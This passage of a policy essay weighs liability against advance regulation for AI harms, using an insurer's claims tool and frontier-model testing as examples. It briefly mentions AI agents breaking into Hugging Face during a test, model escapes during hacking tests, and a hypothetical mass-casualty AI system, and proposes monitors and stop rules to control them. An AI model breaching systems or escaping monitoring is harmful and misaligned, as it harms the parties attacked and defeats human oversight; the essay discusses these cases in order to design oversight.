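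They illustrate their alternative with drug testing. If AI finds promising drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they would ask whether the trials could become faster without becoming less safe, rather than abandon the trials or accept the delay. Reviewers' time is a similar bottleneck, which the Swedish clinics eased by changing which scans received a second reading.

Kapoor and colleagues also favour a broad set of defences, and they consider resilience the most neglected. For an insurer, resilience could mean that a customer like Laura can appeal in two minutes and get her money within days if the refusal was wrong. The insurer's handlers would still miss some errors, but those errors would do less harm. This approach suits errors that a firm can reverse, but does little for a patient whose tumour goes unnoticed for a year. The essay also announces a new organisation to study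 such questions, and it offers an agenda more than a tested plan.

### Lawsuits or rules: four criteria

Much of this debate comes down to whether society should wait for harm and make the firm pay, or set rules in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that should decide it:

1. **Knowledge.** If the firm understands the risk better than a regulator does, liability lets it use what it knows.
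2. **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed the firm's assets, liability is too weak a threat.
3. **Chance of escaping suit.** If victims often don't sue, the firm pays for too little of the harm.
4. **Administrative cost.** Courts spend money only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to keep inspecting firms that may never cause any.

The criteria give different answers for an insurer's claims tool and for a developer's internal tests of a frontier model.

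| | Claims tool | Tests of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Insurer knows most, which favours liability | Developer knows most, but liability may discourage it from looking for dangers |
| Ability to pay | Yes, which favours liability | Not for a catastrophe, which favours rules |
| Escaping suit | Common for small losses, which favours rules | Possible if nobody outside learns of the test, which favours rules |
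| Administrative cost | Lawsuits cost more than most claims are worth | Few developers to inspect, but experts are scarce |

With the claims tool, the insurer can see its own error patterns and could easily pay Laura's A$250, but she probably won't sue. If only one in 20 customers with a wrongly refused claim sues and wins, courts would have to award each winner 20 times the loss, or A$5,000 for a loss like Laura's, to make the insurer pay for all the harm. Courts rarely do that. Shavell also cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

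A regulator could deal with the small losses more cheaply by checking a random sample of refused claims. Suppose the insurer refuses 20,000 claims a year, and the regulator re-examines 400 of them and finds that 24 were wrongly refused. This 6% error rate suggests about 1,200 wrong refusals and A$300,000 in unpaid claims a year, give or take roughly a third. The regulator could order the insurer to find and pay the customers it wrongly refused. It wouldn't need to tell the insurer how many minutes to spend on a claim, because with a liability share close to one, the insurer could work that out for itself.

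The developer's tests differ mainly because the worst outcome is so large. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the harm would come to $10 trillion. A developer with $500 billion would then have a liability share of at most 0.05, even if it were certain to lose the case. If the disaster destroyed the legal system, no court could hear the case.

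Developers understand their models better than any regulator does, which would normally favour liability. But Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls liability partly perverse for frontier AI, because society relies on developers to discover the risks. A developer that looks for a danger and finds it may create evidence for a future plaintiff, so its lawyers might prefer that it not look. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate before anything goes wrong.

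A regulator could set rules for such tests in advance without knowing how to build a frontier model. The rules could require that monitors stay on during hacking tests, that a named person can stop a test, and that the developer reports any escape. Only a handful of companies run tests at this level, so the regulator could visit them often, if it can hire people who understand what they see.

Liability still suits the smaller harms from these tests. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had lawyers and OpenAI could afford to pay for the damage. The same test may therefore need to be covered both by liability for an ordinary breach and by rules made in advance to prevent a catastrophe.

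Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first, but few people think one should replace the other. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) shows why using both generally works better than using either alone. Regulators lack perfect information, and liability weakens when firms escape suit or can't pay, so each makes up for some of the other's failings. Shavell (2012) adds that courts can examine a firm's conduct in more detail because they do so only after harm has occurred. A regulator might set a low minimum for everyone and leave a court to decide whether a particular hospital should have done more.

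That combination fails if meeting the minimum protects a firm from lawsuits, since the firm then has little reason to exceed it. Ball's certificates would create this problem for lawsuits over misuse by customers. The protection may still be worth giving if it persuades developers to accept scrutiny they would otherwise refuse, but the quality of the minimum then matters much more.

### Duties that can be divided

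Some duties divide naturally. A radiologist can correct a scan, the developer can retrain the model, and a compliance officer can make sure the developer does so. Each has access to something the others lack. Gaube and colleagues recommend allocating such tasks explicitly.

Giving two parties the same task is riskier, because each may rely on the other. Suppose a hospital's radiologist and the developer's monitoring team can each catch 80% of a tool's errors. If they work independently, only 4% of errors get past both. But if each relies on the other and catches only half, 25% get through, which is more than the 20% that one careful checker would miss alone.

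Splitting liability can similarly weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a clearer display would cost the developer €5,000 a day and prevent €8,000 of harm a day. If the developer and the hospital each pay for half the harm, the display saves the developer only €4,000 a day, so the developer doesn't build it. The two could share the cost, but only after agreeing on how much the display helps. Letting the victim claim everything from one party, which can then recover part of it from the other, is often simpler, and Europe's new product liability rules allow this.

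A proposal called shared residual liability is meant to avoid this dilution. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) and Lawfare describe it as a response to developers' underinvestment in safety. It is modelled on the American system in which other insurers help cover claims against an insurer that fails. If a developer with $100 billion caused $250 billion of harm, its rivals would together pay the remaining $150 billion. The developer would still lose everything it had, so it would have about as much reason to be careful as before. Its rivals would have a new reason to object to its risky tests.

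To do that, they would need to know about the tests, but developers guard their research closely, and the antitrust suit might make them nervous about discussing it with each other. A careful company might also resent paying for a reckless one that ignored its warnings. The arrangement would probably need a regulator that could inspect every developer and charge the riskier ones more in advance.

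If two people must agree to stop an AI system during a test, each may wait for the other while a dangerous test continues. It is safer to let either of them stop the system and to make one named person responsible for deciding when it restarts. False alarms will cause more disruption under this rule, so it suits hacking tests better than insurance claims.

Parties that share oversight also need to tell each other their assumptions. A developer might design its summary for a handler who has four minutes per claim. If the insurer later cuts that to two, the design is no longer safe, although neither party has broken a promise. The developer could state the assumption in the contract, and the insurer could agree to report any change. A regulator makes assumptions too, for instance that the claims in the developer's tests resemble the insurer's real ones.

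The developer and the insurer might both pass separate inspections that miss the problem. An inspector would learn more by sending a false claim through the AI, the summary and the handler, and seeing whether anyone stops it before the insurer pays.
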